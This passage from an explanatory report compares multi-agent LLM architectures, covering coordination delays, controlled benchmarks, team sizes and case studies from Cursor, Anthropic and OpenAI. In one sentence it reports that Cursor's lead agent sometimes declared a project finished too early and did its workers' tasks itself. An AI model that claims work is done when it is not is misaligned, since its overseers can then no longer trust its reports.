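The theorem assumes a quadratic loss, best decisions that depend linearly on conditions, and a single coherence time for everything. It does not require normally distributed conditions or simple decision rules. It also assumes that the agents' actions do not alter later conditions, which fits coding agents poorly because one agent's edits are often what the others need to know about. The single coherence time is a poor fit too, since facts about a project go out of date at very different rates. The database's limit of 100 orders may hold for months, while a report of which file another agent is editing can be out of date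 within seconds. An orchestrator is better placed to collect facts that change slowly.

### How coupling changes the threshold

Moeller and Krishnamachari show the effect of coupling with n agents that draw on a shared resource, such as a pool of test servers. Agent i chooses xᵢ, its use of the resource above or below a default, and sees its own current need θᵢ. The agents jointly minimize

Σᵢ(qxᵢ²/2 − θᵢxᵢ) + (γ/2)(Σᵢxᵢ)²

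where q determines how costly it is for an agent to depart from the default, and γ how costly it is for the total to do so. A larger γ makes each agent's best choice depend more on the others' needs.

Take five agents with q = 1 and γ = 1, and suppose that one of them has a need of 12. If the other four need nothing, the best choice for that agent is 10. If all five have a need of 12, it is 2. An agent that sees only its own need cannot tell these cases apart and chooses θᵢ/(q + γ) = 6 in both. Averaged over all possible needs, which the model takes to be independent with mean zero and equal variance, the share of the loss that remains is

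η = γ²(n − 1)/[(q + γ)(q + γ(n − 1))]

This gives η = 0.40 and a threshold of about 0.26T. At γ = 4, η rises to about 0.75 and the threshold to about 0.70T. If needs have a coherence time of ten minutes, the threshold is about 2.6 minutes at γ = 1 and about seven minutes at γ = 4. If an orchestrator takes five minutes to gather reports and act on them, the agents do better on their own at γ = 1 but better with the orchestrator's complete view at γ = 4.

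Adding agents raises the threshold only up to a limit, (T/2) ln(1 + γ/q), which is 0.35T at γ = 1 and 0.80T at γ = 4. The time needed to collect every agent's report may keep growing, so in a large enough team it could exceed the threshold even with strong coupling.

Agents can also observe only the nearby part of the system. In one numerical example, 64 agents are arranged in a ring, and information takes longer to arrive from more distant neighbours. When the researchers increased only the distance over which other agents' conditions mattered to a decision, from 0.7 to 6 steps, the best range to observe grew from one neighbour on each side to five.

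### Why biased agents change the answer

In this model, stronger coupling favours the global view because an agent can infer less from its own conditions about what it should do. The agents all want the same result and have no reason to slant their reports, so the reports lose value only with age. In the two-division model of Alonso and colleagues, by contrast, managers are biased, and their reports to headquarters become less informative as the need for coordination grows, so stronger coupling does not necessarily favour a central view.

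The two models also differ in how much decentralized agents communicate. Moeller and Krishnamachari's local agents exchange no messages, while the managers in a decentralized firm share some information about their conditions. In the delay model, either an orchestrator or every peer could receive the complete view, so the threshold concerns what agents know rather than who holds the decision rights. A designer whose agents are both biased and slow to communicate would have to weigh the two effects together, which neither model does.

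### Keeping both views

The threshold applies only when an agent has to choose between a fresh local view and an old global one. If an agent can keep its fresh local data and add an old global summary, in theory it can do no worse than with either view alone, because it can ignore whichever is less useful.

In the two-sensor example, an agent with the current X and an old Y errs only in the Y term, so its expected squared error is (σ²/4)(1 − e^(−2τ/T)). This is half the error from two old readings, and always less than the σ²/4 from the fresh reading alone. At the threshold delay of 0.35T, where two old readings and the fresh reading alone are equally accurate, combining the current X with the old Y halves the error.

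Most subagents can combine the two views this way because they keep their own context when an orchestrator sends them a summary. The threshold is more relevant to an orchestrator that makes every decision from reports, because it has no fresh local data. If the agents share a goal, a designer can therefore have the orchestrator circulate summaries and leave local decisions to the subagents, though the subagents then have to read more tokens.

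Language-model agents do not always use the latest information they have. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, ran 30 workflows in which a requirement changed after one agent had made a plan and before another carried it out. When the agent carrying out the plan fetched the latest requirement but did not check which version the plan was based on, it followed the outdated plan in all 30 workflows. When the software compared the two versions and triggered replanning if they differed, all 30 ended correctly.

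Such checks also take time, and the best time to make them depends on how often things change. With N agents and ρ changes per action, announcing every change takes ρ(N − 1) notices per action, whereas asking just before acting takes one query for each fact the action depends on. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded workflows for five agents over simulated mobile connections and raised ρ from 0.25 to 16. The wait per action grew from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds with announcements but stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds with queries. Announcements were faster only at the lowest rates of change. These figures exclude the time the models spend generating text, which can increase if a changed requirement forces a new plan.

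## Controlled comparisons of the architectures

Whether a team of agents beats a single agent depends much more on the task than on whether the team has an orchestrator. The main evidence comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave the same prompts and tools to single agents, independent agents, orchestrated systems, peer-to-peer systems and hybrids, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams did up to 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial questions and up to 70 per cent worse on sequential planning. Across all tasks, success rates were 46.3 per cent for orchestrated systems, 47.7 per cent for peer-to-peer systems and 46.6 per cent for single agents.

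### What the two kinds of team did

In the orchestrated system, an orchestrator directed three subagents for up to five rounds, and each subagent could take up to three steps per round. The orchestrator cross-checked their findings before writing the final answer.

In the peer-to-peer system, three agents debated for three rounds, again taking up to three steps each per round. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which reuses these designs, describes the peers as working in parallel and sharing their findings between rounds. All agents in both systems had the same goal, so the comparison measures the effects of communication and divided context, but not of bias.

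The study covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. Nine models ran on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two. Kim and colleagues tried to match computing budgets by allowing a single agent more steps than each member of a team, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every architecture.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the teams used more computation. A single agent could take up to 10 steps, the three peers up to 27 in total, and the three subagents up to 45 in total. Orchestrated systems and single agents had almost equal success rates, but the orchestrated systems had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The figure of 4,800 may leave out messages between agents. Extra computation could therefore explain part of the teams' gains on some tasks,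 but not their losses on others.

### Results by task

The table gives the single agent's success rate and the change relative to it, averaged over models.

| Task and benchmark | Number of tasks | Single agent | Orchestrated | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 50 | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 100 | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
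| Workplace tasks (WorkBench) | 100 | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 100 | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 20 | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 20 | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% |

The averages for software and terminal tasks include one extra model, Gemini 3 Flash. The last peer-to-peer figure is calculated from the individual models' scores.

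The changes are relative, so +80.8 per cent on finance means that orchestrated systems answered 63.1 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60.9 per cent for peers. Peers averaged about 3 to 5 percentage points higher on four of the six benchmarks, while orchestrated systems averaged about 2 points higher on finance and 1 point higher on software. These gaps are small compared with the difference between finance and planning.

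Independent agents, which never communicated, also did 57 per cent better than the single agent in finance, so most of the gain there came from working in parallel and the rest from coordination. But the independent agents did 35 per cent worse than a single agent on web research and 70 per cent worse on planning.

### Why finance gained and planning lost

Judging by the agents' logs, the difference may come from how they gathered information. On a finance question, a single agent searched the news, looked briefly at company filings and then followed up one lead at a time, without covering enough ground. An orchestrator had one subagent analyse regulation and news, another read the filings and a third assess the effect on the company's operations, then combined their findings.

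In PlanCraft, an agent has to craft an object in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team had one subagent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting. But looking up the recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third subagent was necessary. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

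Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when agents can work on parts of a task in parallel and do harm when each step depends on the one before. The shop's order screen involves both, since the subagents can write its two halves in parallel but must first settle the interface.

This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly. The researchers did not measure how easily each task divides, or vary that while keeping everything else the same. They gave each benchmark a complexity score, but finance and planning scored almost the same (0.407 and 0.419). The score also partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark, so it can't independently explain their losses. The explanation also fits web research poorly, because agents can easily search different sites in parallel, yet orchestrated systems gained almost nothing there.

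### Overhead and errors

Kim and colleagues also measured each architecture's overhead, shown in the table as the percentage increase in reasoning turns over a single agent. The orchestrated system took 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2, so its overhead is (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285 per cent.

| Architecture | Turns per task | Overhead | Trace-level error amplification | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
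| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Peer-to-peer | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrated | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Orchestration did not save turns in teams this small. The hybrid system needed far more turns than either pure design but did not succeed more often. Its rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was also the highest at 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent among peers and 1.8 per cent under an orchestrator.

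In a January 2026 account of the study, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The figure is a trace-level estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is easy to misread as 17 times as many wrong answers, which is impossible because single agents already failed on 53 per cent of tasks.

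The task-level measure divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's, and the paper puts it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the overall success rates in the table, it is 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for orchestrated systems and 0.98 for peers. Orchestrators caught more of some kinds of error than peers did. Agents left out a fact they had already established in 8.3 per cent of cases under an orchestrator and 11.2 per cent among peers, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. But orchestrated systems did not complete more tasks overall than peers did.

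### Can the results predict the best architecture?

Kim and colleagues used the 260 configurations to fit a formula that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures such as overhead. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit. It still correctly predicts the best architecture for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice, which is possible because architectures can be ranked correctly even when their predicted success rates are inaccurate.

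The 87 per cent figure applies to new configurations on the same six benchmarks, and is weaker evidence about new kinds of task or newer models. When the researchers tried three newer models on web research, the formula predicted each time that the hybrid system would do best, but it never did. With GPT-5.2, the orchestrated and peer-to-peer systems tied at 48 per cent. The peer-to-peer system scored higher with Gemini 3 Pro, by 50 per cent to 44, and the orchestrated system scored higher with Gemini 3 Flash, by 48 per cent to 40.

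The measures of coordination also add little to the prediction. A simpler formula that uses only capability, tools and the number of agents has an R² of 0.360. The study uses a single value for each architecture's overhead, message density and error amplification on all six benchmarks, so the formula can't establish which of these causes a difference. The version described in January had 180 configurations on four benchmarks and an R² of 0.513. The fit worsened when the researchers added software and terminal tasks.

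The most practical result from Kim and colleagues is that adding agents is unlikely to help when a single agent's success rate is already above about 45 per cent. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to the 45 per cent success rate. They report that this rule was right for 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and terminal tasks.

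The published scores reproduce that figure if each single agent is compared with the best of the four team designs. This is a lenient test for weak models, because each score is based on only 20 tasks and the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single one by luck. On terminal tasks, all six tested models below the threshold did better with at least one team design, but only two did better with an orchestrator and only three with peers. The rule may therefore indicate that some team design is worth trying, but not which one.

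The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than 260 configurations might suggest, because they all come from six benchmarks. Once the analysis accounts for this, the p-value of the term that produces the threshold rises from 0.004 to 0.105. The term for the single agent's score alone remains significant, but it shows only that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better. The evidence that teams perform poorly with many tools also weakens, with its p-value rising from 0.002 to 0.205. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

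The models are also dated. Developers released most of them in 2025 and have since replaced them with far stronger ones. According to the prediction in the January account, smarter models would "accelerate" the need for multi-agent systems, but according to the journal article's title, capable models can outgrow them.

### What newer models change

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) points out that later comparisons address two different questions: which system makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and whether a system's results justify however much computation it uses.

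*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In its main benchmark, agents have to rebuild 200 programs, each from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not read. With Sol, the strongest of the three models tested, a single agent scored 0.52 on hidden tests, and 0.58 when told to plan, write and verify. An orchestrated team with the same guidance scored 0.63 but cost six to seven times as much as the single agent with guidance. The guidance therefore raised the single agent's score about as much as adding the team did.

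When the lead delegated only planning and wrote the code itself, the team scored as well as the full team at about half the cost. Delegating planning worked here because the agents first had to discover what the program did, and several could probe it at once. On another benchmark, which supplied the file layout and the tests, delegating coding worked best in eight of ten settings. That benchmark has only 16 tasks, but the pattern fits Kim and colleagues' view that the useful structure depends on which part of a task divides well.

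The results fit less well with a threshold at 45 per cent, because Sol gained from a team despite a solo score of 0.58, and gains were generally larger on easy tasks than on hard ones. However, the two studies use different kinds of score, and Samway and colleagues let their teams spend more. Results also varied between models. On a sample of 30 tasks, an orchestrated team raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 5.9 points and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 4.0, although Haiku delegated readily.

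The two studies' results are both consistent with giving the hardest work to the strongest model, whatever its place in the hierarchy, although they seem to disagree about where to put that model. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, where the subagents did the searching, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator beat the reverse arrangement in all three model families, for example by 42 to 37 per cent with Claude models. Samway and colleagues found that a stronger lead raised the score considerably even when the workers stayed the same, but the lead wrote most of the code in their planning teams.

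### Do direct messages help?

Samway and colleagues also gave every agent in their orchestrated teams a tool for messaging any other running agent. Sol's score did not change measurably, but the score of Luna, the weakest model, fell by 7.1 points. Workers sent one another less than one message per task, and most messages were reports to a lead that would have received the workers' results anyway. About half of Luna's attempts to send a message failed, often because it named an agent that didn't exist. These results agree with the poor results of Kim and colleagues' hybrid system, but they do not show how peers would perform without a lead.

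*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested peers with no lead agent on machine-learning competitions. Each system used the GLM 5.2 model and had 24 hours on the same hardware. A single agent's chosen submission would have won a medal 55.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 45.2 per cent when the agent could delegate to subagents, 52.4 per cent for three agents working separately, and 33.3 per cent for three agents that could broadcast messages to one another.

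Much of the broadcasting team's loss came from choosing the wrong submission. If it had always submitted its best work, it would have won medals 53.0 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for the single agent. The choice was based on each agent's own validation scores, which may be hard to compare between agents. The comparison covered only 14 competitions. The three parallel agents also shared one graphics processor, so the figures may understate what peers could do with more hardware.

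### Equal budgets and other tasks

Budget-matched comparisons are less favourable to teams. *PACE* combines nine studies with 516 multi-agent configurations and finds no consistent advantage for teams when single agents are allowed several attempts or both sides have the same budget limit. The average difference was 0.042 in favour of single agents. Eight of the nine studies favoured the single agent on average, and the ninth, which compared systems at similar levels of computation, favoured teams by 0.020. *PACE* suggests that teams may still gain when agents have different evidence or make different errors, but the nine studies do not establish this.

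An orchestrator can help when a problem crosses the boundaries between agents. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) compared a single agent, an orchestrated system and a peer-to-peer system on nine factory-control problems. The single agent and the peers each succeeded 93 per cent of the time on average, and the peers used tokens most efficiently. But the peers did worse at tracing a fault across several agents' areas, because none of them could replan the whole process. The orchestrated system always solved one such problem, which involved rerouting conveyor belts.

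Agents may also choose different structures for different tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an Anthropic team whose agents had only messaging tools. When the team translated mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, about a dozen agents became sub-leads between the lead and the rest. On a knowledge-base task, a team using the same model stayed flat.

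## How many agents, and how many per coordinator

An extra agent speeds up a job only if it can work in parallel with the others and saves more time than they spend coordinating with it. Teams in which every agent can message every other have done well with about ten agents and worse with 100. Most runs with hundreds or thousands of agents have divided them into groups or layers. An orchestrator can direct more subagents than a human manager can direct people, but its context still fills up. Each extra layer of coordinators adds another summary in which details can be lost.

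### Counting relationships

The number of agents that one coordinator directs is its span of control. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain mathematically why managers struggle with more than a handful of subordinates. In the version that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937), in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, reprinted, a manager has to keep track of three kinds of relationship: with each subordinate, with every possible group of subordinates, and between each subordinate and each of the others. For n subordinates the total is

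n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

| Subordinates | Pairs among them | Graicunas's lower count | Graicunas's full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 21 | 44 |
| 5 | 10 | 41 | 100 |
| 6 | 15 | 78 | 222 |
| 12 | 66 | 4,161 | 24,708 |

The full count overstates a manager's load. It counts every possible group once for each member and gives a group that never meets the same weight as a daily conversation. For 80 subordinates it is about 5 × 10²⁵, although they form only 3,160 pairs. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates and probably four. But this limit depends on assuming that a manager can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates.

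Graicunas made an exception for people whose work does not affect their colleagues'. A British infantry general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. The same exception applies to agents. An orchestrator that joins ten parts may have 45 interfaces to check if every part connects to every other, but only nine if the parts form a chain, and none if they are independent.

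### When another agent slows the job

Suppose a job takes one agent W minutes, n agents can divide it evenly, and each agent spends c minutes dealing with each colleague. The completion time is

T(n) = W/n + c(n − 1)

Adding agents reduces the first term and increases the second. The derivative, −W/n² + c, is zero at n = √(W/c). If W is 640 minutes and c is 10, the fastest team has eight agents and finishes in 150 minutes. If W were four times as large, the fastest team would have only twice as many agents.

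Few jobs divide completely. If only a share p of the work can run in parallel, the time becomes (1 − p)W + pW/n + c(n − 1), and the best team size falls to √(pW/c).

| Agents | Minutes if all the work can run in parallel | Minutes if half of it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 |
| 4 | 190 | 430 |
| 8 | 150 | 430 |
| 16 | 190 | 490 |
| 32 | 330 | 640 |

When half the work must be done in sequence, the best team has about six agents, and 32 agents take as long as one. If communication took no time, this formula would reduce to Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict how much faster a program runs on more processors. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup is 1/[(1 − p) + p/n], so it cannot exceed 2 when p is 0.5, or 10 when p is 0.9.

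Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this law on teams of one to five agents. Each job had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. When they assigned the subtasks in advance, teams sped up most on highly parallel jobs and hardly at all on highly sequential ones, as the law predicts. The median speedup was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks and coordinated by message, the median speedup was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. These teams overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before the code they depended on was written. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned subtasks.

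The comparison favours assignment because the researchers already knew which subtasks depended on which, whereas a real orchestrator has to work this out. With fixed assignments, the slowest agent in each round typically finished 2.64 seconds after the average one, but only 1.42 seconds after it when agents could pick up any remaining subtask.

The value of c includes monitoring as well as messages. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, apply the economics of firm growth to agent systems and argue that the cost of monitoring rises as the system grows, as it does in companies. A designer who counts only messages between agents will therefore choose too large a team.

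### How many reports fit in one context

Graicunas also argued that people can attend to only about six things at once. A language model can read far more, but its context window still limits it. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each subagent returns a 4,000-token report, an orchestrator can read at most 50 reports per round. The window must also hold the task description, the orchestrator's own reasoning and anything kept from earlier rounds. If these take up half of it, the limit is 25.

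An orchestrator with many specialists also has to read about them before it can choose among them. *SSR* (2026) measured this on 250 queries. With a short description of every agent in the prompt, the orchestrator read 771 tokens for 10 agents, 6,481 for 100, 31,890 for 500 and 63,645 for 1,000. A search program that picked out at most ten candidates kept the prompt near 770 tokens however many agents there were, and cut the response time with 1,000 agents from 2.6 to 0.8 seconds. The search only helps if the right specialist is among the candidates it picks.

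In practice, other limits often apply before the context is full. The coding teams in Samway and colleagues' paper averaged only 4.2 to 5 workers.

A second layer of coordinators raises the limit. If the top orchestrator directs 50 leads and each lead directs 50 subagents, the system has 2,500 subagents. Each lead then has to compress 200,000 tokens of reports into 4,000, so the top orchestrator receives 2 per cent as much text as the subagents wrote.

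Layers can also save time. In the earlier example, suppose 16 workers form four groups, each lead spends ten minutes on each of its workers, and the top orchestrator then spends ten minutes on each lead. Coordination takes 80 minutes and the work takes 40, so the job takes 120 minutes, compared with 150 for the best team without layers. However, this arrangement requires five coordinators that do none of the work, and the estimate assumes that they pass on information without losing any.

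### Control loss across layers

The economist Oliver Williamson dropped that last assumption in a 1967 model of how large a firm can grow. In his model, only a fraction α of a subordinate's work serves the superior's aims, because instructions and reports change a little as they pass between ranks. These losses multiply with each step, so a firm with a span of s and k steps from top to bottom has sᵏ workers at the bottom but only (αs)ᵏ workers' worth of useful output.

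If α is 0.9, a single orchestrator with 50 subagents gets the useful work of 45. The two-layer system with 2,500 subagents gets the useful work of 2,025, or 81 per cent. Total output still rises, but each agent does less useful work for the same computation. If perfectly directed work is worth 1.3 times what it costs, the system is worth running with two layers (1.3 × 0.81 = 1.05) but not with three (1.3 × 0.73 = 0.95). Williamson's full model also includes managers' salaries, which lower the limit further.

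Following Graicunas's advice with a span of five, 2,500 workers would need five steps, and at the same α only 59 per cent of their work would be useful. A wider span needs fewer layers, but coordinators who supervise more agents may check each one less carefully, which would lower α.

The 0.9 is only an illustration, and designers of AI systems can raise α in ways that Williamson's managers could not. A subagent five levels down can read the user's original request word for word, and its coordinator can run the code instead of relying on a report about it.

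### An optimum near eight

Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the same effect in AI teams. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and calculated the average number of tokens used per agent. For most of the applications, this average was lowest with about eight agents.

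Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because total token use kept rising as teams grew. Suppose four agents used 40,000 tokens and eight used 64,000. The average per agent would fall from 10,000 to 8,000, but the job would take 60 per cent more tokens. The larger team would be worthwhile only if it built a better application or finished sooner, and Wu and colleagues do not report quality or time by team size.

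They also propose a team with a coordinator and specialists, based on Brooks's surgical team. It completed 84 per cent of the required functions on five applications, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an older framework that gives agents fixed roles, but it used four times as many tokens. The coordinated team scored slightly higher than Claude Code, 85.7 to 82.0 per cent, and took about a third longer. These tests did not vary the number of agents, so they do not show how many agents one coordinator should manage.

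### Ten teams of ten

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about size. The researchers gave agents 12 hours on tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code for graphics processors or writing formal proofs. The members of each team worked in separate copies of the task and shared their findings on a forum, without a manager. On the four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, scores fell as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 per cent.

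The paper explains this with a simple model. If the score of one attempt is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + a_N σ

where a_N is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92.1. The model thus predicts that the teams will do 12.7 per cent better, and they actually did 17.0 per cent better. One team of 100 gets only a single attempt, so it needs a much higher average to compete.

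The model correctly predicted whether teams of ten would beat ten single agents on nine of the 12 tasks. The results for very large teams are less certain. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size, and in teams of 64 and 100 the forum's index showed only new and unread posts, which may have made older findings harder to use. The method also needs a reliable way to pick the best result.

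On the three tasks reported, teams of ten with a manager did worse than both teams with a forum and ten independent agents. On a groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. The manager assigned the work, and workers had to wait for it and received one another's findings only through it. A manager with nine workers was far below the 50 reports that fit into a large context, so the delay mattered long before the context limit did.

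### Eighty agents and a chief executive

Each of Wang and colleagues' agents could submit a complete solution, whereas Anthropic tested teams that had to build one product together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. In one version of the prompt, Anthropic told the agents to form teams. In another, it specified which teams to form, and in a third, it named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

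The three prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad because they ran too fast for people and had unintelligible interfaces. A CEO of 80 agents has 79 direct reports, which may be too many. But the forum also stayed open to everyone after a CEO was named, and Destefanis and Aste found in smaller teams that giving an agent the title of coordinator does not by itself make messages go through it.

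The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but merged few, because the agents often abandoned changes that conflicted. The merged share fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

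These figures measure how well the agents handled shared code, not whether the game improved. Even the groups that merged nearly everything produced a poor game. No agent could tell whether the game was fun, and better coordination could not make up for that.

### From locks to planners

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, changed how it organized its agents several times while trying to run hundreds of them on one codebase. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company began with equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them worked at the pace of two or three. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

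Cursor then introduced a hierarchy and revised it several times. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a version with a planner, a lead and workers could go only as fast as its slowest worker. In the next version, a single lead planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. It sometimes stopped launching workers, did their work itself, or declared the project finished too early. Lin attributes this to the lead having too many roles at once.

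In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole job and writes no code. It can give part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker edits its own copy of the code and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report, including any concerns and departures from the plan, to the planner that requested the task. Planners also read the latest code, which limits how much information they lose through summaries.

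Cursor had also tried sending every change through one agent for quality control. With hundreds of workers, this agent became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. Requiring perfect code before saving each change caused similar delays, because a small error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggested that an agent clean up a separate copy before release. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 changes an hour.

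The main test project was a web browser built from scratch. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) credits it to thousands of parallel agents, though most runs peaked at several hundred at once. The browser ran but was never meant for outside users. Cursor did not compare its designs in controlled tests, and it switched models during development, so some of the improvement may not be due to the hierarchy.

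A later version of the system also had contention between planners. According to The Decoder, the contention was worse when the planners were aware of each other, because their conflicting edits interfered with one another. The agents therefore recorded their decisions in shared design documents and linked the code to them, and a neutral agent resolved merge conflicts. Unlike the agent that the company had removed, this one handled only conflicting changes, so other changes did not have to wait for it.

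Cursor's experience seems to contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, whose teams did better without a manager. The results probably differ because the agents in that study shared ideas but not files, so one agent's mistake could not break another's solution. Cursor's agents had to divide up one codebase, and one of them had to take responsibility for the difficult parts.

### Ten thousand agents

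The largest well-documented run produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another. It gave the groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once.

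People at OpenAI made the main decisions about resources. A group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group that solved Navier–Stokes. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a computer check of the proof took another 17 hours.

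The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message had only one recipient, most pairs never exchanged a message, even if all the messages were sent within the successful group. OpenAI does not describe how that group divided its work or whether it had leaders, so its success offers little guidance on how to organize a group that large.

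It is also unclear whether the problem needed 10,000 agents, because OpenAI gives no results for smaller groups on the same problem and updated its model during the run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe another way to organize about 10,000 agents, counting every agent that has ever done research in their system. A few hundred lead researchers compete for computing time by writing proposals, which three AI judges score. A lead with a grant directs a group of about a hundred. The human in charge sets the budgets and topics but assigns no tasks, so nobody at the top has to read 10,000 reports or know in advance which questions are promising.

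Proposals add overhead because agents can write them easily. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. The system's main result so far is one group's finding that a language model can reach the same quality with about 30 per cent less computation. Other groups have tested this claim and disagree about it. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a central planner or an unorganized group that has the same computing budget.

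### Which tasks allow large teams

A task can use many agents when each can contribute without waiting for the others and when checking a contribution takes much less work than producing it. Searching software for security flaws has both properties. Anthropic had 45 agents running Mythos Preview search the same 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum and no assigned areas. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. The 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million.

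The group used about four times as many tokens, so the fair comparison is flaws per million tokens, which was about 10 for the group and 3 for the independent agents. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to search. The group also missed some of the flaws the independent agents found, since only 12 appeared on both lists.

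In this search, a list of 266 flaws is useful even if the agents that found them never agreed on anything. In mathematics, one correct proof is enough, and a proof checker can reject the failed attempts. Neither task requires the agents to combine everything they produce, but building a large program does. Cursor's system could grow because the browser has many fairly separate parts, and compilers and tests catch many of the errors where those parts meet. A game has to be coherent and enjoyable as a whole, which no program can test.

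The shop's order screen has two halves and one interface. Dividing it among ten agents would create new interfaces inside each half, and the agents would have to agree on all of them before the screen could work. The shop could still use ten agents to test the finished screen, each with a different phone or type of customer account, because each fault report is useful on its own.

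## How errors and misconduct spread, and who catches them

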